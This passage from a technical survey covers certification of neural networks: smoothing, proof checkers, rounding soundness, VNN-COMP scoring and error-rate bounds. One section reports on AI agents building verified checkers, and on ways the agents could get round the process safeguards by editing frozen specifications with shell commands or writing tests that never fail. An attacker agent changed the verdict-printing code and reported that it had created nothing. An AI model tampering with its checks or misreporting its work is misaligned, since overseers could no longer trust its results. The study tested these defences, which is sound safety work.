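Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The certifier also misses few robust predictions. When Tobler and colleagues attacked the MNIST network with several standard methods, the share of predictions that survived was 1.72 percentage points above the certified share. On CIFAR-10, the network limits certified accuracy. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified figure of 78.1% at the same radius for more advanced designs, which their program can't yet handle.

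### Randomised smoothing

The other method places no conditions on the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its name and its standard bound. It turns any classifier f into a *smoothed classifier* g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest,

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each input number. In other words, g predicts whichever class f reports most often for noisy copies of x.

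Suppose f reports the top class with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

To see why, move the input by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may leave the region that f assigns to the top class. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible region has a single flat boundary at right angles to the move. For such a region, the probability of the top class falls from p to

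Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, a move of d = 1 lowers the probability from 0.99 to about 0.63, and a move of d = 1.16 lowers it to ½. The probability of any other region falls by less, so g's answer does not change up to that distance.

Smoothing is closely related to the margin test. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of the top-class probability has the Lipschitz bound 1/σ in x. This bound comes from the noise, so it doesn't depend on the weights of f. In the example, the margin is 2.33 and L is 2, which gives the same radius.

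The certificate is useful only if f still recognises noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) follows a newer approach, in which a second network removes the noise before f classifies the image. For ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the denoiser has 552 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the classifier has 305 million.

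### Sampling, confidence and what a third party must rerun

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
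4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The formula for the radius is a theorem, and all the uncertainty comes from step 3. The procedure returns too large a radius with probability at most 0.1% for any given input. Someone who certifies 10,000 predictions should allow for about ten wrong certificates.

The sample size also limits the radius. If all n copies receive the same class, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so a bound of p = 0.99 requires 688 copies. Even 100,000 copies give a radius of only about 3.8σ.

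A third party can't check the result from the counts alone, whereas Farkas multipliers prove their claim regardless of who supplied them. A dishonest prover could invent the counts or repeat the sampling until the noise was favourable, so the checker needs the input, σ and the ability to run f, and has to draw its own noise. This takes as much computation as producing the certificate, unless the checker uses fewer samples and accepts a smaller radius. For a Lipschitz certificate, the checker needs the weights, but it can recompute L once and then run the network once per input.

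The user must also deploy g instead of f. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use fewer samples and abstain when the vote is close. With 100 samples, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change g's answer but may be able to make the vote so close that the program abstains.

| | Lipschitz margin | Randomised smoothing |
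|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | the weights and the input | the input, σ and the ability to run f |
| Cost per input | one run of the network | usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs; 14 seconds on CIFAR-10 in Sun and colleagues' tests, 110 seconds on ImageNet in Cohen and colleagues' |
| Guarantee | certain if L and the arithmetic are right | wrong with probability at most α |
| Conditions on the network | must have a small, computable L | must recognise noisy inputs |
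| Largest models in these tests | 2 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 857 million parameters (Sun and colleagues) |

Hu and colleagues regard even a 0.1% rate of false certificates as unacceptable for security-critical uses. This is a fair objection to smoothing, but a Lipschitz certificate is certain only if the program that computes L is correct, and most such programs have no machine-checked proof.

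### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The Lipschitz margin figures below come from Hu and colleagues, and the figures for smoothing with a fixed σ come from Sun and colleagues. The ordinary accuracy given for smoothing is its certified accuracy at radius 0.

| Images | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 55.8% at 0.42 |
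| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% at 0.5; 35.3% at 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% at 0.5; 52.4% at 1 |

Hu and colleagues report the best results of any Lipschitz method on nearly all their tests, and their accuracy on ImageNet kept rising as they enlarged the network. Smoothing still certifies more than twice as many correct ImageNet predictions at radius 1 as their method does. Cohen and colleagues had used smoothing to reach 37% at that radius in 2019.

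Smoothing with a fixed σ trades accuracy against certified radius. With σ = 0.25, the CIFAR-10 classifier certifies nothing at radius 1, while σ = 1 reaches larger radii but cuts ordinary accuracy to 48%. Sun and colleagues therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input. They prove that the certificate stays valid as long as that choice doesn't change within the radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities are added. The theorems have been checked in Lean, a proof assistant.

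The method beats earlier ways of adapting σ at most radii, and it takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. In the same tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the method's main benefit is that one system covers a wide range of radii. At a radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10, every method Sun and colleagues tested has a certified accuracy below 10%, which a classifier could get by always predicting the same class.

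### Extensions to language models

Adding Gaussian noise makes sense for brightness values but not for words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the standard theorem doesn't carry over to language models because their input comes from a fixed vocabulary.

SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), it came with the first formal certificate against such attacks. But the certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* weakens this assumption by allowing a small probability that the attack still succeeds after the changes. Both versions depend on how particular attacks behave,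 so they may not hold for a new kind of attack. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the type of attack, because it covers every change within the radius.

Models that take both images and text are an easier case, since noise can go into the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports certified robustness against attacks hidden in images. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the model must generate an answer for each of tens of thousands of samples, so the paper also studies how the radius and the accuracy depend on the number of samples.

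### Do small distances describe real attacks?

Critics object that a ball around the input is the wrong set to certify, and Mangal and colleagues summarise two complaints. The first is that the ball is too small, because real attackers don't limit themselves to faint noise. For example, researchers have fooled face recognition with printed glasses and made vehicles misread stop signs with patches. The second is that the ball is too large, because it includes changes that only someone with complete control over every input number could make.

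Both faults would appear in the shop's fraud-scoring network. Suppose its inputs include the refund amount and the age of the account. A fraudster can wait a year before making a claim, which may move the input a large distance, but can't alter numbers that come from the shop's own records. The distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of units, since it adds squared euros to squared days.

Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails it is unsafe in security-critical uses. They add that the methods extend to some larger changes. For example, the rotations of an image don't form a ball, but researchers can certify a range of angles because the angle is a single number. They also argue that nobody can formally define "means the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both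 networks at once.

The argument about meaning explains why certificates use distances, but it doesn't show that the distances match the threat. The rotation example is more helpful because it starts from what an attacker can do and then looks for numbers that describe it. The shop could likewise set a separate limit for each number a customer can influence. Those limits form a box, which the case-splitting proofs can handle if the network is small enough.

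## Errors in checkers, solvers and floating-point arithmetic

A checker can accept a proof about a neural network even though the claim is false. The checker may contain a mistake, or the formula it received may not express the user's intended question. Even if both are right, the proof usually describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the network in use rounds its results.

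Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and about 16 in double precision. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100 and ten copies of 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 4 and then 104, which is correct. If it starts with 100, the first addition gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens with the other nine copies, so the result is 100.

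### A Marabou checker with exact arithmetic

Marabou's checker closes a leaf of a proof tree if the largest value of the combined equation is negative. Suppose this value is the sum above minus 102. The true value is 2, so the leaf should stay open, but a three-digit checker that starts the sum with 100 gets −2 and closes it. Marabou's first checker, written in C++, uses floating-point arithmetic with far more digits. It could still make this kind of error, but only if the true value were much closer to zero. Rounding can also make the checker reject a valid leaf.

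Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe a replacement checker written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. Imandra calculates with unlimited precision, and its prover works directly on the program that will run. On proofs for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the new checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, though it finished every example in under 40 minutes. The team had not yet proved the new checker correct, only some of the linear algebra that such a proof would need.

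A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, reported Imandra proofs of the following statements:

- If the multipliers at a leaf give a combination that is always negative, the linear constraints there have no solution.
- If those constraints have no solution, neither does the linear part of the verification query at that leaf.
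- The two phases of a ReLU unit cover every case, so a split loses no solutions.
- Each of Marabou's eight rules for deriving one limit from another is valid for ReLU units.

Desmartin and colleagues call the statements about leaves the certified core. They have not yet combined all four into a theorem that the whole query has no solution whenever the checker accepts the tree. Until they do, a mistake in the code that walks through the tree could still make the checker accept a bad proof.

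Desmartin and colleagues compared the C++ and Imandra checkers on 90 proofs from a robot-navigation benchmark. Both accepted every proof, but the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They think much of the difference comes from their choice of data structures rather than exact arithmetic. The version they verified stores vectors as plain lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. In 2023 they also tried a faster format that is harder to verify.

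Rounding in Marabou can produce a proof that fails even when the checker uses exact arithmetic. If the multipliers are slightly off, the exact result may not be negative, and the checker will correctly reject the leaf.

### Two checkers for the same certificate

Solvers for logical formulas have had proof checkers for longer. Philipp tested how far one can rely on such checkers alone, in a study of ordinary programs rather than neural networks. AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications.

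The study's main test case is Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus turns a program and its specification into formulas and accepts the program if the solver z3 finds all of them unsatisfiable. A bug in z3 can therefore make a wrong program look verified. Philipp's agents changed z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. If z3 can't justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which always fails the check. The certificate can then pass only if the final contradiction doesn't depend on that step.

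Most certificate formats in the study have two checkers. The agents first wrote a specification and a soundness proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a small trusted kernel, and generated a reference checker from them. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. For most Verus formulas, a false certificate would pass only if both checkers wrongly accepted it. Formulas about machine-level numbers, including floating-point ones, have only one checker.

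Verus relies on z3, whose answers the checkers are meant to check, so the arrangement looks circular. Philipp therefore certified every z3 answer that Verus had used to verify the three fast checkers. The reference checkers don't depend on Verus. Together with 17 example programs, this produced 3,726 formulas. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and the single checker for machine-level numbers accepted the other 16. Checking took 1,345 seconds, about as long as the 1,405 seconds Verus had needed. But Philipp and his agents wrote the example programs, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how much of other people's code the format would cover.

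Tests, including comparisons with the new checkers, found defects in three existing proof checkers, each of which accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was contradictory. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it parses −010 as −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the second requirement written as −010, drat-trim processes it as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false. Another, lrat-check, accepts a final step that cites no earlier steps.

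Philipp also found defects in five solvers. Four of them (z3, clasp, Boolector and Bitwuzla) returned "unsatisfiable" for problems that have solutions. In clasp, the same bug could also produce a wrong "optimal" answer. None of these bugs affected the 3,726 certified formulas.

### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

The remaining defective solver, Sundance, produced correct proofs for the wrong problem. A solver's input file can contain temporary assumptions, which a later command withdraws. Sundance ignores these commands and keeps every assumption. If a file assumes that x is true, withdraws this, and then assumes that x is false, the assumptions still in force are consistent, but Sundance would combine both, report a contradiction and supply a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted a proof of this kind because the combined assumptions were contradictory. To catch the error, a checker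 has to read the original file itself and confirm that every assumption in the proof is still in force. Marabou's proofs carry a similar risk because they don't cover its preprocessing of the query.

Philipp's own system had a flaw of this type. One of its programs recomputes the formula that Verus should have sent to z3 and compares it with the one Verus sent. That program's specification failed four of six independent reviews, although the program had reported full success every time. One reviewer built a file containing a symbol that two trusted programs split differently, and the system certified a false claim. After the repair, the two programs agreed on two million random or deliberately altered inputs.

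This comparison covers only the last step of Verus's translation. Philipp knows of three bugs in the earlier steps, each of which lets Verus accept a program that breaks its specification. When this happens, z3's answer is right and the certificate is valid, but the formula no longer describes the program. The checkers' own code doesn't use the features that trigger the bugs.

### What stays trusted

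Each program in the study comes with a list of what its user still has to trust:

- the Isabelle kernel and its code generator
- the compilers
- Verus's early translation steps and its standard library
- the programs that read input files and print verdicts
- the specifications
- the tools that stop agents from tampering with specifications and tests

No person has read the programs that interpret input files. Philipp relies on second implementations and on planting errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them. The reader for machine-level numbers has no second implementation, and its original tests missed 15 of 18 planted errors. One missed error was a mix-up between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

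Once reviewers approve a specification, the system freezes it so that agents can't edit it, but it can still be flawed. One checker's frozen specification, for example, requires only soundness, so a checker that rejected some valid proofs would still satisfy it.

Philipp then planted defects to find out which safeguards would catch them. The verified checkers rejected all five forged certificates, but the tools that enforce the process leaked in six places:

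1. Agents couldn't change a frozen specification with their editing tools, but they could with ordinary shell commands.
2. The scan for commands that switch off verification missed one in a file with an unusual extension.
3. The same scan missed a command that ran over two lines.
4. Empty tests and tests that could never fail passed.
5. No rule required anyone to run the program that checks Verus's translation.
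6. A change to the trusted code that prints the verdict could make it print "verified" for a rejected proof.

An AI agent playing the attacker came up with the last of these and stated in its final report that it had created nothing. After repairs, the safeguards stopped every planted defect, but Philipp notes that the repairs targeted exactly these defects. The safeguards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still bypass them with a program they don't monitor.

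### Theoretical and practical soundness

Even with perfect checkers and translations, the network in the proof would still differ from the one that runs. In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to make a network violate properties that a verifier has proved. Their method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turn this difference into a general distinction. Write f for the exact function that the weights define and suppose that the property is f(x) ≥ 0 on a set X. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its "yes" implies that

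f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Let E be the environment in which the network runs, including its processor, its software, the precision of its numbers and the order of its additions. This order can change from run to run, so a single input may have several possible outputs. Call the set of these outputs r(x, E). A verifier is *practically sound* for E if its "yes" implies that

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x, E) and every x in X that the machine can represent.

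Suppose the sum in the three-digit example is a network's output, and the property requires an output of at least 102. The exact network outputs 104 and satisfies the property, but a deployed network that starts the sum with 100 violates it.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval they compute always contains the exact value. But it may not contain the deployed value. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets 104 without any rounding, so its interval runs from 104 to 104 and excludes the deployed output of 100. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever an environment may add numbers in any order. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the result is still about f. The Imandra checker therefore doesn't account for this discrepancy, and neither does the Dafny-verified certifier, whose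 specification also assumes exact numbers.

In practice, the order of arithmetic operations depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. The same effect can make a language model give different answers to the same input, which matters for proofs that a model produced a recorded output. To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misbehave in others. One such network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another.

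They ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are part of the method behind α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed the dependence on precision. Of the three dependences on the order of additions, every configuration caught the easiest and missed the hardest. The network with the hardest dependence never misbehaved in the environments they tried, although some orders of addition would cause it to.

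These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding undermines a proof about an ordinary network. But the risk also exists without sabotage. Szász and colleagues cite other work in which reordering a network's additions alone produced misclassified inputs.

Szász and colleagues consider it most promising to fix the environment completely and have the verifier follow the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, so that interval bounds cover the deployed output. Any change to hardware or software then requires a new proof, and the verifier has to model every detail. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the order that gives the smallest or largest result. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general, and they show that obvious choices such as adding the largest numbers first don't always work. Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic,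 which stores a set number of digits after the point and has rounding errors that can be bounded in advance. They did not build a practically sound verifier, so they did not measure the overhead of either remedy.

### How VNN-COMP judges an answer

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, has all of these problems because its organisers don't know the right answer to most tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track of 3,373 tasks in 24 sets and an extended track of 245 tasks. Each task has a network, a property and a time limit. The networks classify images, detect malware, advise aircraft and control machines, and the largest has 138 million parameters.

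Every tool has to read the property the same way. Until 2026, the competition used the first version of VNN-LIB, a file format that lacked a well-defined syntax and a standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages. It can also express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. All sets in the main track came in both formats, and the organisers want to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 from 2027.

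A correct answer, whether "the property holds" or "the property is violated", earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores 0. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each set gets 100, so the highest possible score in the main track is 2,400. The table gives the results for thirteen tools. Its last column also counts "violated" answers without a valid counterexample.

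| Tool | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
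| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Agate's developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck came second. Two people had an AI coding tool write it over two months.

A tool that answers "violated" must supply an input as evidence. Earlier competitions tested this input with a small tolerance, which in effect changed the property being checked. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance, and both would be right. In 2026, the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and compared the result with the exact specification.

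In the earlier example network, x lies between −1 and 1, and outputs y ≥ 1.5 are forbidden. An input of 1.00001 doesn't count as a counterexample because it lies outside the limits. If a permitted input gave y = 1.5002, it would be a full counterexample, and any tool that had returned "holds" would lose 150 points. If it gave y = 1.49995, it would fall within the rules' output tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The tool that found it would get its 10 points, but the organisers wouldn't penalise tools that had returned "holds".

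A tool that answers "holds" supplies no evidence, and the answer counts as correct unless someone else finds a full counterexample. Guessing "holds" therefore gains points on average if the chance of a refutation is below 1 in 16. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and answers "holds" if it finds none that break the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. On a set of image-generating networks, the organisers still counted nine of its "holds" answers as correct, more than for any other tool, and marked two of its answers as incorrect. NNV and n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

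Two sets in the main track are meant to expose false "holds" answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary searches, and SAT ReLU turns logical formulas with known answers into networks. The organisers plan to explore using known answers directly in the scoring. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require a proof for every "holds" answer.

With that rule, an answer based on sampling would earn nothing, and the organisers could reject a false proof even if nobody had found a counterexample. The leading tools would have to record evidence for their linear bounds. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating proofs, but Marabou isn't among the thirteen tools. The organisers would also need a checker that is both fast and correct. At 106 seconds per proof, the Imandra checker would use nearly all of the 116 seconds the competition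 allows for an ACAS Xu task.

Proofs would also make rounding a problem for scoring. A proof would normally apply to the network in exact arithmetic, but the organisers test counterexamples on the network with rounding. If an output lies very close to the limit, one tool could submit a valid proof and another a valid counterexample for the same task, and the organisers would have to decide which version of the network the task is about.

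## Certificates of how often a predictor is wrong

The shop's fraud-scoring network will misjudge some requests, so nobody can honestly certify that it never does. What the shop needs to know is how often it happens. A claim of this kind has the form

P(f is wrong on x) ≤ δ, for x drawn from D,

where D is a probability distribution over inputs, such as next month's refund requests. A prover can derive the bound from the network's weights, which gives certainty but requires a mathematical description of D. Or it can draw inputs from D and count the mistakes. That works for any network, but the sample may be misleading, so the result is a statistical certificate, as in randomised smoothing.

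### Proving accuracy from the weights

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points and treated every possible sequence as equally likely.

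There are 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the network on all of them and count the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network. Each extra number in the sequence would multiply the number of operations by more than 64, and four was the longest length feasible for the team.

A shorter proof has to cover many sequences at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network finds the maximum. Extracting such knowledge from trained weights is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copy numbers to the output in proportion to that attention. In the sequence 10, 50, 49, 12, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the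 output is 50.

One of their proofs uses only the fact that attention forms a weighted average. It checks sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 5, 20, 40, 12, it checks sequences that combine 40 and 12 with only 5s or only 20s. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the mixed sequence right. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³, and because many cases share intermediate results, the proof takes only 2²⁵ operations. The accuracy bound falls to 95.3% because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever the network fails on any of the simpler sequences used to cover it.

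Even shorter proofs involve checking only pairs of numbers. They bound each part of the network separately and combine the worst cases, which can make the overall bound very loose. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y with an error of at most 0.1, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is never below −0.1, but adding the separate worst cases gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because y is taken to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the predictable share of the second part, here −y, into the first before taking the worst cases.

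| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with the predictable share moved | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without this step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with one part simplified and its error bounded crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

All five rows describe the same networks. Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain program, given any weights, returns a number no higher than the true accuracy, and a record of running that program on the network's weights. A checker can repeat the run.

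Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, which has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that pattern alone lowers accuracy only slightly. But simplifying each matrix separately and allowing for the worst combination of errors gives an error bound orders of magnitude above the true error, which makes the accuracy bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst cases, but this would give a heuristic estimate, not a proof.

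### Later work on compact proofs

The same approach can help judge explanations of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recalls that two teams published incompatible but seemingly valid accounts of how the same network performs an algebraic task. A better account should allow a tighter bound for the same length of proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) mentions a case in which a more detailed explanation of such a network did so.

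People had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate them with a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the internal values of all layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the error of this description through the network:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l,

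where K limits how much the layer can stretch a distance, like the Lipschitz bounds used for robustness. With K = 2 in every layer, an early error can grow by a factor of 1,024 over ten layers. The method gives no useful bound for a whole model, only within single layers of one kind. The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, so compact proofs remain far from the language models people use.

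*Spec2Weights* (2026) starts from networks whose structure is known in advance. A language model reads a specification, such as a checksum for card numbers, and writes a program that sets every weight of a small network without training. The paper certifies 12 of 15 such networks, some on domains of up to 10¹⁶ inputs. It also proves that, under a certain condition, running the network on every input remains a valid proof regardless of the order of additions. This addresses the rounding problem from the previous section. Trained networks don't come with a known structure, so this success doesn't carry over to them.

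### Counting failures in a sample

Nobody can write down the distribution of next month's refund requests, but the shop can test its network on a sample. Let p be the unknown probability that the network misjudges a request. If the requests are independent, the probability that it gets n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls as p rises, and it reaches α when

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For any higher p, the probability of a clean test is below α. So if a tester reports this value as an upper limit whenever a test is clean, the limit will be too low in at most a fraction α of tests. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.30%. To lower it to 0.01%, the shop would need about 30,000 requests without a mistake.

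If the network makes x mistakes, the upper limit is the p that solves

P(at most x mistakes in n trials) = α.

One mistake in 1,000 requests raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.30% to 0.47%. These limits are called *Clopper–Pearson* or exact binomial bounds. Testers who also want a lower limit usually split α between the two, which raises the upper limit after 1,000 requests with no mistakes to 0.37%.

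The calculation is simple, but it depends on four conditions that the numbers alone can't confirm:

- The draws must be independent. A thousand requests from the same ten customers are worth much less than a thousand from different customers.
- The distribution must stay fixed. If fraudsters change their methods after the test, the limit no longer applies, and for agents the tools may change as well.
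- The scorer, who decides whether each answer was right, must be reliable. If the scorer overlooks half of the mistakes, a limit of 0.30% really means 0.60%.
- The tester must fix the plan beforehand. Suppose a supplier tests 20 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.30%, and publishes only a clean result. Each network has a 5% chance of a clean test, so the supplier has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

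### Checking a result with less data

A third party who can run the network can repeat the test with fresh requests. Checking that someone trained the network properly is harder. Suppose a payment company trains a fraud classifier on its own large dataset and says that no classifier of the same type would do much better. A shop can measure the classifier's error rate on its own customers, but that doesn't rule out a much better classifier of the same type.

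*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate for claims about how often a predictor is wrong. It applies to training algorithms that learn about the data only through *statistical queries*, such as "what share of requests does the current classifier misjudge?" Each query may depend on earlier answers, and the algorithm must work whenever every answer is within some tolerance τ of the truth. Many common methods, including gradient descent, fit this form.

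For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the certificate is the list of all k queries with their answers. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the training algorithm again but takes every answer from the list. If the algorithm asks for something that isn't there, or ends with a different classifier, the checker rejects.
2. It estimates the answers to all the queries on its own data and rejects if any listed answer is too far off.

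The checker needs less data because it knows all the queries before it looks at its sample. During training, the algorithm chooses new queries in response to earlier answers, so it can pick up accidents of its particular sample. The best known methods of preventing this need a sample that grows roughly with √k, and Ngo and Kim cite a lower bound showing that this is essentially the best possible. With the queries fixed in advance, a standard inequality shows that

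ln(2k/δ)/(2τ²)

samples are enough to get all k estimates within τ, except with probability δ. For τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,600 samples for 10,000 queries and 3,500 for a million. The same increase in queries makes the trainer's sample about ten times as large.

Ngo and Kim prove that if the checker accepts, the classifier meets the algorithm's goal on the checker's own distribution, except with a small probability. This holds even if the payment company used different data or made up the list, because the listed answers still have to match what the shop sees. A rejection may mean only that the shop's customers differ from the company's. If the goal is to do nearly as well as the best classifier of a given type, an accepted classifier may still be poor, because the best one may be poor.

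This method saves data but not computing time, since the checker repeats the training run. If training involves random choices, a dishonest trainer could pick favourable ones. Ngo and Kim therefore derive the choices from a cryptographic hash function, but the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of separate rounds of randomness. Their theorem covers only a fixed number of rounds, so it doesn't apply to the usual way of training large networks, which draws a new random batch of data at every step.

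### Rare outputs of a language model

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even a single prompt has a failure rate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability p that the answer is harmful. If one answer in a million is harmful, a sample of a few thousand will probably contain none. The binomial upper limit on p is still useful, but the lower limit is 0, which holds for every model and so gives no information.

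Their method gets a better lower limit on p by calculating probabilities instead of counting answers. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. The possible answers form a tree in which each step adds a token, and the probability of a branch is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The program searches this tree for harmful beginnings and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed p, even if the search is incomplete.

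To decide where to look, the program compares the model's internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and favours branches that resemble the harmful ones. If this guide is misleading, the program finds less and the lower limit is weaker but still valid.

Nazeri and colleagues evaluated the method on three models. In four experiments, each with one prompt, they tested 40 combinations of prompt and settings on two of these models, allowing 1,000 generated tokens per combination. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in any of the 40. The tree search gave a lower limit above 0 in 38, but most of these limits were tiny. The largest was 1.3 in a million, and in that case the upper limit from sampling was 10%. Such a result proves that harmful answers are possible but gives very little information about how often they occur. Some of the scorers were only short word lists.

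*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer. It always extends the most likely unfinished answer, and it tracks the total probability of acceptable answers, violations and unsettled branches. If these totals are 60%, 25% and 15%, the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 60% and 75%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) calculates its bounds the same way, and the width of its interval equals the total probability of the branches it cuts off.

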